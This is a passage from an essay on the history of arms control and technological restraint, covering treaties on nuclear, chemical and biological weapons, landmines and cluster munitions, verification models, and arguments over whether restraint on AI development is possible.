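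Very few states have declined a weapon of great value without an adequate substitute. Egypt gave up its nuclear ambitions after Israel defeated it in 1967, even though Israel had built a bomb by then, but mostly because it could not obtain nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and China had both refused to supply them, and Egypt could hardly have made them alone.

Ukraine is a better example of a country giving up weapons it might badly have needed. In 1991 it inherited the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Moscow controlled the launch systems, so Ukraine would have needed time and money to make the weapons usable, but some Ukrainian politicians wanted to keep at least a few as protection against Russia. Under pressure from both Russia and the United States, Ukraine sent them all to Russia by 1996, in return for aid and written assurances about its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014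 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, so other governments are unlikely to want to do what Ukraine did.

The sceptic can still make a narrower claim, since none of these cases involves a state that believed a weapon would be decisive, expected a rival to get it, had no substitute and still chose not to build it. That matters for AI because many people describe superintelligence in these terms. But there have been few weapons of that kind, so the lack of an example is weaker evidence than it sounds. The sceptic also has to show that superintelligence would be valuable to whoever built it, because makers who could not control it would have little reason to want it, however powerful it was.

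### The ideas that came back

In 2018 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik. An explosion the following year, which American officials linked to the programme, killed at least five people. In October 2025 Russia's top general reported that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours.

Putin presents the missile as a way around American missile defences, which the 1972 treaty limited until the United States withdrew in 2002. One of the Pentagon's main reasons for cancelling its own version was that ballistic missiles would always get through. Moscow was no longer convinced of this, though it probably should have been, since Russia has far more warheads than American defences could stop.

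The United States has revived the space-based interceptors it once cancelled. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the military to develop and deploy them as part of a missile defence system now known as Golden Dome, and the Space Force awarded contracts for prototypes later that year. Two earlier obstacles had eased, since the treaty was no longer in force and rockets had become much cheaper. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to stop only one or two North Korean missiles would still cost at least $161 billion over twenty years. The two revivals may now reinforce each other, as American defences give Russia a reason to build unusual missiles and those missiles give Americans a reason to want more defences.

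Sweden is debating nuclear weapons again. Jimmie Åkesson, the leader of the Sweden Democrats, has called for reviving the Swedish nuclear programme, according to Zhuravlov (2026), summarising a *Bloomberg* report. In a poll early in 2026, about 17 percent of Swedes supported a Swedish bomb and 68 percent opposed it, almost exactly the same as in 1965.

Sweden now relies more openly on other countries' nuclear weapons. It joined NATO in 2024 and agreed in spring 2026 to cooperate with France on nuclear deterrence. In June, neighbouring Finland lifted its ban on bringing nuclear weapons into the country. In October, Sweden sent Gripen fighters to NATO's annual nuclear exercise (Regeringskansliet, *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon*, 2026). Sweden still declines to build a bomb, but it seems less willing to go without the protection of nuclear weapons.

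| Weapon | Given up | Since then |
|---|---:|---|
| US nuclear-powered cruise missile | 1964 | Russia announced one 54 years later |
| Swedish nuclear weapons | 1968 | Still none after 58 years, but the debate has reopened |
| US biological weapons | 1969 | No known return after 57 years |
| South African nuclear weapons | 1989 | Still none after 37 years |
| US interceptors in space | 1993 | The United States revived the plan 32 years later |

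AI Impacts says that most of the pauses in its historical evidence have lasted about fifty years. This is a useful rough figure, but it doesn't show how long such pauses last in total, because many of them began in the 1960s or later and have not ended. The cases are also too few and too different to give a meaningful average.

These cases suggest that restraint lasts about as long as the reasons for it. Teller's bomb is unlikely to return, because the geometric reasons against building it have not changed. Restraint can end more easily when it depends on a treaty, a high price or a friendly ally, because any of these can change while people still know how to build the weapon. American engineers in Nevada showed in 1964 that a reactor could power a missile, and Putin announced Burevestnik, a missile of that kind, in 2018. Restraint still coincided with a delay of 54 years, and by the end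 of it the Soviet Union, the American missile's intended target, had been gone for 26 years.

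## Why some weapons agreements held and others failed

A government that gives up a weapon alone has to worry about rivals that keep theirs. An agreement can ease that worry only if the rivals comply. Since the 1860s governments have signed agreements about bullets, gas, battleships, submarines, germs, missiles and mines. Some have held for generations, while others collapsed within weeks of a war starting. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare these attempts and count an agreement as a success if it changed what states did, even if only for a while or with a few violators. By that generous standard arms control sometimes works, but they stress that this is rare.

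### What makes an agreement hold

Five conditions seem to matter most:

- The weapon has little military value, or something else can do its job.
- The line between what is allowed and what is forbidden is clear.
- Only a few states have to take part.
- Each state can see whether the others are complying.
- A state that cheats can expect to lose more than it gains.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gives a very similar list, but Scharre helped write that report too, so the two lists are not independent. Both lists come from reading cases, not from a statistical test.

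A weapon's military value probably matters most to whether an agreement restricting it holds. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, yet governments have banned gas and kept nuclear weapons, because nothing else gives them the same power over an enemy. Gas does have some military use, since the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to wear masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. But explosives can do most of what gas does, and the enemy can respond with gas of its own.

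Blinding lasers were an easier case. In the early 1990s several armies could have fielded lasers that permanently blinded soldiers, and in 1995 a Chinese company was already advertising one. That October governments agreed to ban them, and no army is known to have made them a regular weapon since. The ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than legally killing him. The ban shows that governments can prohibit a weapon before it reaches the battlefield, though they gave up very little in this case.

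A clear limit helps an agreement hold because states at war have to judge each other's behaviour quickly. In the Second World War, anyone could understand the rule "no gas", and a commander could enforce it by keeping the gas in storage. The limits on bombing were vaguer. Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities, but German aircraft hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both countries soon abandoned their restraint.

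The rules for submarines were clear enough, but crews could not follow them. A warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and then get its crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shoot, and it had no room for survivors. Governments still restated the rules in 1922, 1930 and 1936. Hitler ordered his submarines to obey them on the day Britain declared war, but began to allow exceptions within weeks. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after Pearl Harbor. A ban on submarines would have been easier to obey. Britain proposed one in the early 1920s, but France and others refused.

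The number of parties matters because each one brings its own rivals. In 1922 five naval powers fixed the relative sizes of their fleets, with Britain and the United States at 5 each, Japan at 3, and France and Italy at 1.75 each. Japan resented its share and let the limits lapse at the end of 1936. Most of the Cold War treaties needed only two countries to agree, and third countries later helped to undo them. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences because it was worried about North Korea and Iran, and Russia complained that a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles did not bind China.

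No police force punishes states that cheat, so agreements depend mostly on the fear that others will respond in kind. Nazi Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with gas but never used it against an army that could respond with gas. An agreement's legal status seems to make little difference. States broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement, has controlled exports of chemical and biological materials since 1985.

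### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

Rivals seldom let each other's inspectors look wherever they like, even though this could remove the fear of secret cheating that keeps states from disarming, and would cost far less than an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections reveal too much. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base.

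They set this out in a model with two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the first state will keep a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is what the state gains from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the second state can offer as a reward for compliance. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, since its cheating is discovered if the weapon works or if monitors catch the attempt. The right side is what it can expect to gain.

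Suppose S is 10 and k is 1. The table gives the lowest chance of detection that would keep the state honest.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (λ) | Gain from success (G) | Detection needed (τ) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 50 | 33% |
| 10% | 80 | 67% |
| 20% | 50 | 88% |

The faster a state could build a weapon, and the more the weapon would change the balance of power, the closer the monitoring has to be. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons per state is therefore easier to police than a total ban, because a few hidden bombs would matter much more if other states had none.

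The monitoring also has to be safe for the state that accepts it. If inspectors would learn so much that the inspectors' government would do better to attack or build up its forces, the inspected state will keep them out. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to guard against cheating, but not so much that it creates this danger. When no level of openness meets both conditions, no agreement is possible, even if both sides want one. In the model, if openness carried no military risk, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

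Inspection is hardest for things that are small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods or kept near other secrets. Plants that produce nuclear material are large and few, so inspectors can watch them without learning much else. But turning that material into a bomb can happen at almost any military base, and it looks much like ordinary explosives testing.

Iraq is the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings show that he and his officials feared what inspectors might reveal. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded him, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American leaders took the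 obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, governments could limit battleships because they took years to build, and a spy or a newspaper reader could tell when a country was building one. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain refused them, partly because its stocks of war material were so low that it did not want France to see "the bareness of the cupboard". A freeze on American and Soviet missiles, proposed in 1964, would also have needed inspectors, and it failed. By 1972 the two countries could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and they agreed to limits without inspections.

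The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles travelled on vehicles and could be hidden from satellites. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled for much narrower access, including a sensor outside a Soviet factory that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing its design. The two rounds involved the same rivals and weapons but different ways of inspecting, so the comparison looks almost like an experiment. However, Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between them, and he wanted an agreement far more than his predecessors had.

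Coe and Vaynman did not choose their cases at random, so we can't tell from them how often openness is the obstacle. But the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so their argument would be important even if it applied nowhere else.

A more serious weakness of the model is its assumption that a state will act once it catches another cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy, or NIPP (2026), complains that Washington usually avoids confronting violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The 1987 treaty partly supports this complaint. Russian tests of a forbidden missile came to light in 2012, but the United States didn't make a formal accusation until 2014 and didn't leave the treaty until 2019. Detection worked reasonably well, but Russia was still able to keep both the missile and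 the treaty for seven years.

### Germs and gas

President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

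The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. From the mid-1970s much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

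Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but without inspections the United States had no good way to show it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the convention as a case study in how hard verification can be. A fermenter that grows anthrax can also grow vaccines, and a small laboratory can hold enough germs to start a large stock. Negotiators spent the late 1990s working on a system of inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of its own biodefence research. The case fits Coe and Vaynman's argument well, though they do not discuss it.

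The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993 and brought into force in 1997, has inspectors. Members had to declare their stocks and destroy them while international staff watched. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes between them. The United States destroyed the last of this stock in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. Most of the stock was old and armies no longer planned to use it, which helped because inspectors could watch its destruction without learning much of value.

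Syria shows the limits of such inspections. In August 2013 its government attacked the suburbs of Damascus with the nerve agent sarin, killing hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American estimate. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it had not declared everything, and its air force used sarin again in April 2017. It also repeatedly dropped chlorine, which every country needs for uses such as treating water.

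The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and struck again with Britain and France a year later. Brundage and colleagues call the consequences for President Bashar al-Assad minimal, which is fair, since he stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. His victims had no gas, so he did not have to fear that they would use it against him. Still, inspectors had got rid of most of his chemical arsenal, and the later attacks would probably have been worse if he had kept it.

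### Nuclear tests, spread and numbers

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect such tests from a distance, but underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil while the Soviets would accept no more than three, so the treaty left underground tests out. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow the design of weapons, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

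A treaty to ban all nuclear tests followed in 1996. It has never formally taken effect, because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Testing still became rare. Countries had carried out about 2,000 tests in the half-century before the treaty, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea tested in the two decades after it. The countries with the most advanced weapons already had data from their earlier tests, so they gave up less by stopping than a newcomer would.

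Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Before 1991 inspectors mostly checked material that countries had declared, and they missed a secret bomb programme in Iraq, a member of the treaty. Governments responded in 1997 with an optional agreement that lets inspectors look more widely. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failures, though weaker earlier systems did fail. This record cannot rule out cheating that was never detected.

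The nuclear powers have done less to keep their half of the bargain. The continually updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates the world's total at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026. That is an 83 percent drop, but the vast majority of it came in the 1990s.

Treaties were only part of the reason for those cuts. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and both sides had far more warheads than they had uses for. In the autumn of 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through two announcements, without a treaty or inspectors. The treaties of the period mainly limited missiles, bombers and the warheads deployed on them, and did not require anyone to dismantle the warheads.

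It is harder to say what the earlier Cold War treaties achieved, because each superpower had tens of thousands of warheads while the treaties were in force. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, argues that they kept the arms race from getting worse. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, thinks the superpowers also used arms control to protect their joint dominance from other countries. Both could be right, and a treaty may last longer because it serves the interests of its two strongest members.

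The long decline in nuclear warheads has nearly stopped. During 2025 the total fell by 144, but the number available for use rose by 141 to 9,745, according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. The total is falling only because the United States and Russia are still dismantling warheads they retired earlier. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon.

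The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Russia offered to keep the main limits temporarily. The United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

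Those six months passed without a new treaty. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*), and they announced no talks on reducing arsenals. China has always refused such talks because its arsenal is much smaller, with about 620 warheads compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

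After the end of New START, the United States and Russia could each deploy more warheads without building new ones. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the United States has about 1,900 warheads in reserve and Russia has about 800 long-range ones. Each country could load some of these onto existing missiles and bombers long before the two governments could negotiate a replacement treaty.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

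A 1980 agreement allowed armies to use landmines if they kept them away from civilians, for instance by fencing and marking minefields. Many armies ignored the rules. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines in 68 countries were killing thousands of civilians a year. A group of charities then campaigned for a complete ban on mines that target people, and 122 states signed one in 1997. By 2022 the treaty's 164 members had removed more than 53 million mines from their arsenals, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

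Many of the same campaigners went on to campaign against cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter smaller bomblets over a wide area. Some of the bomblets fail to explode and can kill people who find them years later. NATO aircraft dropped about 380,000 bomblets during the 1999 war over Kosovo, and even a 5 percent failure rate would have left 19,000 unexploded. In 2008, 94 states signed a ban on cluster munitions.

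The ban forbids members from ever using cluster munitions, but its definition leaves out some weapons that most people would call by that name. Australia, for example, made sure it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank bomblets. Scharre and Lamberth think this was shrewd drafting, because a simple rule carries more moral force than one full of exceptions. The narrow definition also made the ban easier to join.

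Both bans have now lost members that fear Russia. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Its government argued that the weapons would help it stop a large attack, and that it made no sense to rule them out when Russia was using them in Ukraine. That month the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom in how to defend their territory. Finland, which has by far the longest border with Russia of any NATO country, gave similar reasons. All five countries had left the landmine treaty by the end of February 2026.

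Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not release a country that is at war. Instead, in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension. It pointed out that Russia had never joined and was using mines on a huge scale.

The conditions for success explain the withdrawals fairly well. These governments had joined the ban when an invasion seemed unlikely. Mines are useful to a small country that expects one, and the state they feared was never bound by the ban. Still, about 160 countries remain members, and most of them have no stockpiles left, so their armies would have to buy or make mines before using them again.

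### What the agreements left alone

Agreements have changed how many weapons states hold, where they test them, whether they use them and how far the weapons spread, but they have done much less to limit knowledge of how to make them.

| Agreement | What it changed | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban (1963) | Members moved their tests underground | Design of new weapons |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Fewer states sought nuclear weapons | Existing arsenals, and civilian skills useful for a bomb |
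| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | States stopped openly keeping such weapons | Research on defence against germs |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Members destroyed 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons | Industrial chemicals such as chlorine |
| Blinding laser ban (1995) | Armies did not adopt the weapon | Other military lasers |
| Landmine ban (1997) | Members gave up more than 53 million mines | Mines held by the largest military powers |
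| New START (2010) | Limits on deployed long-range warheads | Warheads in reserve and short-range weapons |

The Biological Weapons Convention comes closest to restraining the early stages of weapons work, since it forbids states to develop biological weapons as well as make them. But it lets members keep germs for protective and peaceful purposes, and it does not ban research. These allowances are hard to avoid, because doctors need to study dangerous diseases and armies need vaccines. Von Neumann had worried that useful and harmful knowledge were too close to separate, and governments got around this problem by restricting what people may do with the knowledge.

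That leaves a risk even in countries that comply with the convention. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. An independent scientific panel later found the genetic evidence less conclusive than the FBI had suggested. If the FBI was right, the spores came from research that the convention allows.

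## What the weapons record can and cannot prove

People often generalize directly from weapons to all technology. Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* (2026) points out that the Soviet Union duplicated the American atomic bomb within four years and that several more states followed. It concludes that technology spreads once it exists, and that a global ban on AI would probably be unenforceable from the start.

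The spread of the bomb is evidence about whether states copy a weapon that already exists, and that evidence is mixed, since only nine states have one after eighty years. To show that powerful technologies always get built, one would need to know how many could have been built and how many were. Nobody has that count, and any attempt at it would have errors in both directions.

### Which weapons get counted

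Suppose governments have seriously considered 100 powerful weapons that would have worked, and have built 50 of them. Historians know about all 50 of those, but only 10 of the 50 that governments turned down. In these 60 known cases, governments seem to have built 83 percent of the workable weapons they considered. If historians also mistake 20 unworkable ideas for cases of restraint, the figure falls to 63 percent. With more than 40 such ideas, it would fall below the true figure of 50 percent.

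Maas's essay on Verfassungsblog is mainly about the first error. He thinks his list may be too short because it includes only publicly documented cases. A government that drops an idea early leaves few records, and later generations may not realise that anyone took the idea seriously.

Secrecy can also make restraint look more common than it was. In 1985 a careful researcher would have recorded that South Africa had no bomb and that the Soviet Union had given up germ weapons, and would have been wrong about both. Some states that appear to show restraint today may also have secret programmes.

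Maas's own list includes ideas that were unworkable or outclassed, which weakens it as evidence of restraint. Among them are Excalibur, the X-ray laser that never worked, and electric cars, which were about as common as petrol cars in America around 1900. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars to a taste for touring and a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were heavy and ran down quickly, so this may have been an ordinary commercial failure. In a version for an online forum, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint, and lessons for AI*, he acknowledges that many of the cases need further analysis and says he does not yet think restraint is warranted for AI. He concludes only that people should be slightly more optimistic about whether restraint is possible.

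Someone who relies on general knowledge is likely to overestimate how often governments build weapons, while someone who reads a list compiled to show that restraint is possible may underestimate it.

### Do the Aztecs count?

Supporters of a general law also draw on the history of invention. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that technologies appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs there.

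These coincidences are good evidence that one inventor's restraint changes little, because another is often close to the same invention. They are weaker evidence about rules that apply to every inventor, since nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. They also include only inventions that somebody made, and nobody could compile a matching list of inventions that two people independently decided not to pursue.

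Barnett and colleagues add that isolated societies end up with similar technologies. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, street grids and professional armies. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, disputes this in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts, but wheelbarrows don't need animals.

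Someone who believes in a general law could reply that the Aztecs were not a truly technological society. Maas takes up this kind of reply in a more recent essay, *No True Scotland*, where he considers five ways to decide which societies count:

- They had the familiar signs of civilisation, such as great buildings, roads and armies.
- They left lasting art.
- They served the needs of their own people well.
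- They survived shocks and enemies better than their neighbours.
- They helped to bring about the Industrial Revolution.

Maas rejects all five. If we count only societies that have certain technologies, it is circular to say that every society we count developed them. A test based on what has lasted favours people who built in stone. In the second century the Kushan rulers of what is now Peshawar built wooden towers at least 400 feet high, taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning repeatedly set them on fire and nothing remains. Oppressive societies also invented useful things, and some well-equipped states fell to rivals with simpler tools.

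Maas finds the last test the most interesting, because many people assume that modern capitalism made technology follow a more predictable path. Historians still disagree about whether cheap coal, printing, a large population or a habit of making improvements was essential to the Industrial Revolution, so nobody can say which earlier societies were heading toward one. Maas therefore wants to count every society as evidence and then decide how much weight each deserves. He accepts that we can usually learn more from recent societies similar to our own.

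Looking for exceptions is a fair way to test a claim that contains the word "always", since one real exception is enough to refute it. Exceptions are less useful for forecasting. The Aztecs had no rival with carts until the Spanish arrived, so their wheeled toys are weak evidence of what two modern powers would do while watching each other.

### "Eventually" can be a long time

Even a law that every possible technology eventually gets built would not establish when any of them will arrive. Bostrom proposed such a law, the technological completion conjecture, in 2009 and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes it as the claim that every capability the laws of physics allow will eventually be obtained, provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease.

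The condition at the end affects what the conjecture implies about bans. If it refers to research in general, as Bostrom seems to intend, the conjecture implies that people will eventually build even the technologies they have banned, as long as science continues in other fields. If it refers only to research on the technology in question, the conjecture would not apply to a technology whose ban was permanent and effective. On either reading, the conjecture does not specify when a technology will be built.

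A simple calculation shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that in each year there is the same chance, p, that someone will build a technology that people have so far declined to build. The probability that restraint lasts for t years is

S = (1 − p)^t

and the average delay is 1/p years.

| Chance each year | Restraint lasts 10 years | Restraint lasts 50 years | Restraint lasts 100 years | Average delay |
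|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 100 years |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 20 years |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% | 10 years |

In every row, the probability that restraint survives falls towards zero over time, so Bostrom is right that someone eventually builds the technology. But the average delay is ten times as long in the first row as in the last. People who argue about whether a technology is inevitable often ignore the length of the delay, which matters most. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that many people worried about AI make this mistake and treat a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all.

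The yearly chance that a technology is built depends on how many parties could build it. If ten countries could, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of doing so in any year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent, and the average delay is about ten years. If one country drops out for good, the delay grows by only about a year, but if nine drop out, it grows to a hundred years. Restraint can therefore look pointless for a single country even when restraint by nearly all of them would be very valuable.

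The yearly chance that restraint ends is rarely constant. It rises as a technology gets cheaper and its missing parts become available. Cheaper rockets, for example, made interceptors in space more attractive. If the chance starts at 1 percent and rises by one percentage point a year, restraint has a 10 percent probability of lasting twenty years, compared with 82 percent if the chance stays at 1 percent. A war or the end of a treaty can also raise the chance suddenly. And countries do not decide independently, because once one starts to build, its rivals have a new reason to do the same.

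The yearly chance that someone builds a technology can also fall if stigma grows, experts retire, or a substitute improves. Long restraint is also some evidence that the chance was low all along. Suppose an observer initially thinks that 1 percent and 5 percent a year are equally likely. If nobody has built the technology after fifty years, the observer should be about 89 percent confident in the lower figure. That reasoning works only if conditions have stayed roughly the same, so fifty years of restraint would be weak evidence about a technology that has just become a hundred times cheaper.

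### Valuable technologies that people held back

Weapons are a small part of technology, and people have also held back civilian inventions that were worth a lot of money. The research group AI Impacts looked for cases where someone had a strong incentive to use a technology but held back because of risks to others or ethical concerns. Jeffrey Heninger studied three of these cases in detail. The estimates below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

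| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, and local opposition that became national |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the covid pandemic | Ethics boards |

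These figures are rough. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023), which summarizes the three studies, gives somewhat different ones, with a higher cost for nuclear power and a less definite one for challenge trials. Korzekwa also warns that his writing sounds more confident than he is.

This form of geoengineering would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, which is close to the climate control von Neumann expected. Korzekwa estimates that it would cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which many governments could afford alone. For decades most climate scientists avoided the subject. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, published a paper on it, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Campaigners still stopped experiments, arguing partly that nobody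 had shown the method to be safe, though experiments were needed to find out whether it was.

Nuclear power is a case of partial restraint. Many countries built reactors, while others, such as Italy, banned them. In the United States, safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of capacity cut the cost by a steady fraction, as usually happens with a new technology. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and high costs discouraged further building. Restraint can therefore reinforce itself, even when the people who began it did not plan this.

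Restraint can be a serious mistake, and Korzekwa thinks the current rules for nuclear power are an example. He also thinks challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. In these trials, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then infect them on purpose, which is faster than waiting for them to catch the disease. The first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. Korzekwa suggests ethics boards and regulators are cautious because people blame them when an approved study goes wrong but give them little credit when one goes well.

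It is less clear how strongly anyone was tempted. Much of the benefit of a faster vaccine or cleaner air goes to the public, so drug and electricity companies could collect only part of it. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

Grace's wider list includes fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and vaccines against group A streptococcus. American regulators barred human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She adds that some inventions are delayed even when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than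 people commonly think.

Editing the genes of human embryos is a useful test of restraint because one scientist broke the rule against it. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No wave of imitators followed, which is evidence that restraint can survive a violation. But it survived partly because two edited children posed no danger to anyone else. Korzekwa notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a rule that stopped nearly everyone would not be enough.

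In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called on researchers not to create mirror-image bacteria, whose molecules would be reversed versions of those in natural life. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognise such bacteria. They also thought nobody could make one for at least a decade, so the call is not yet an example of successful restraint. But it shows that some researchers will oppose a line of work in their own field before it produces anything.

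### Decisive power

Barnett and colleagues reply to nearly all of these cases. They argue that countries could limit nuclear power because coal, gas and other sources did the same job for a similar price. They admit that cloning is an exception, but say that it would take many decades to give a country any real advantage and has been possible for only about one generation. They say that restraint fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and that nuclear weapons are the right test.

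The reply holds for most of the civilian examples. Geoengineering would cool a country's rivals too, and getting a vaccine a month earlier gives an army little advantage. These cases refute the claim that people build every valuable technology, but not the narrower claim that they build the ones that give their owners decisive power over rivals.

Drago objects that the narrower claim is unfalsifiable. It can become circular, like the claim that states give up only weapons they do not need. He also questions the example of energy. Renewable power was once far too expensive to replace fossil fuels, and became competitive because governments and investors supported it for years before it became profitable. Policy helped create this substitute, as it did when the United States promised to defend its allies.

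The historical evidence for the narrower claim is also thin. Barnett and colleagues mention Catholic monarchies' attempts to control the printing press through censorship, Britain's efforts to keep industrial machines from foreigners in the early nineteenth century, and American limits on encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years as the software spread through the internet. In all three cases, governments were trying to control the use or spread of a technology that already existed, so none of them shows that a government could not have stopped a new technology from being developed.

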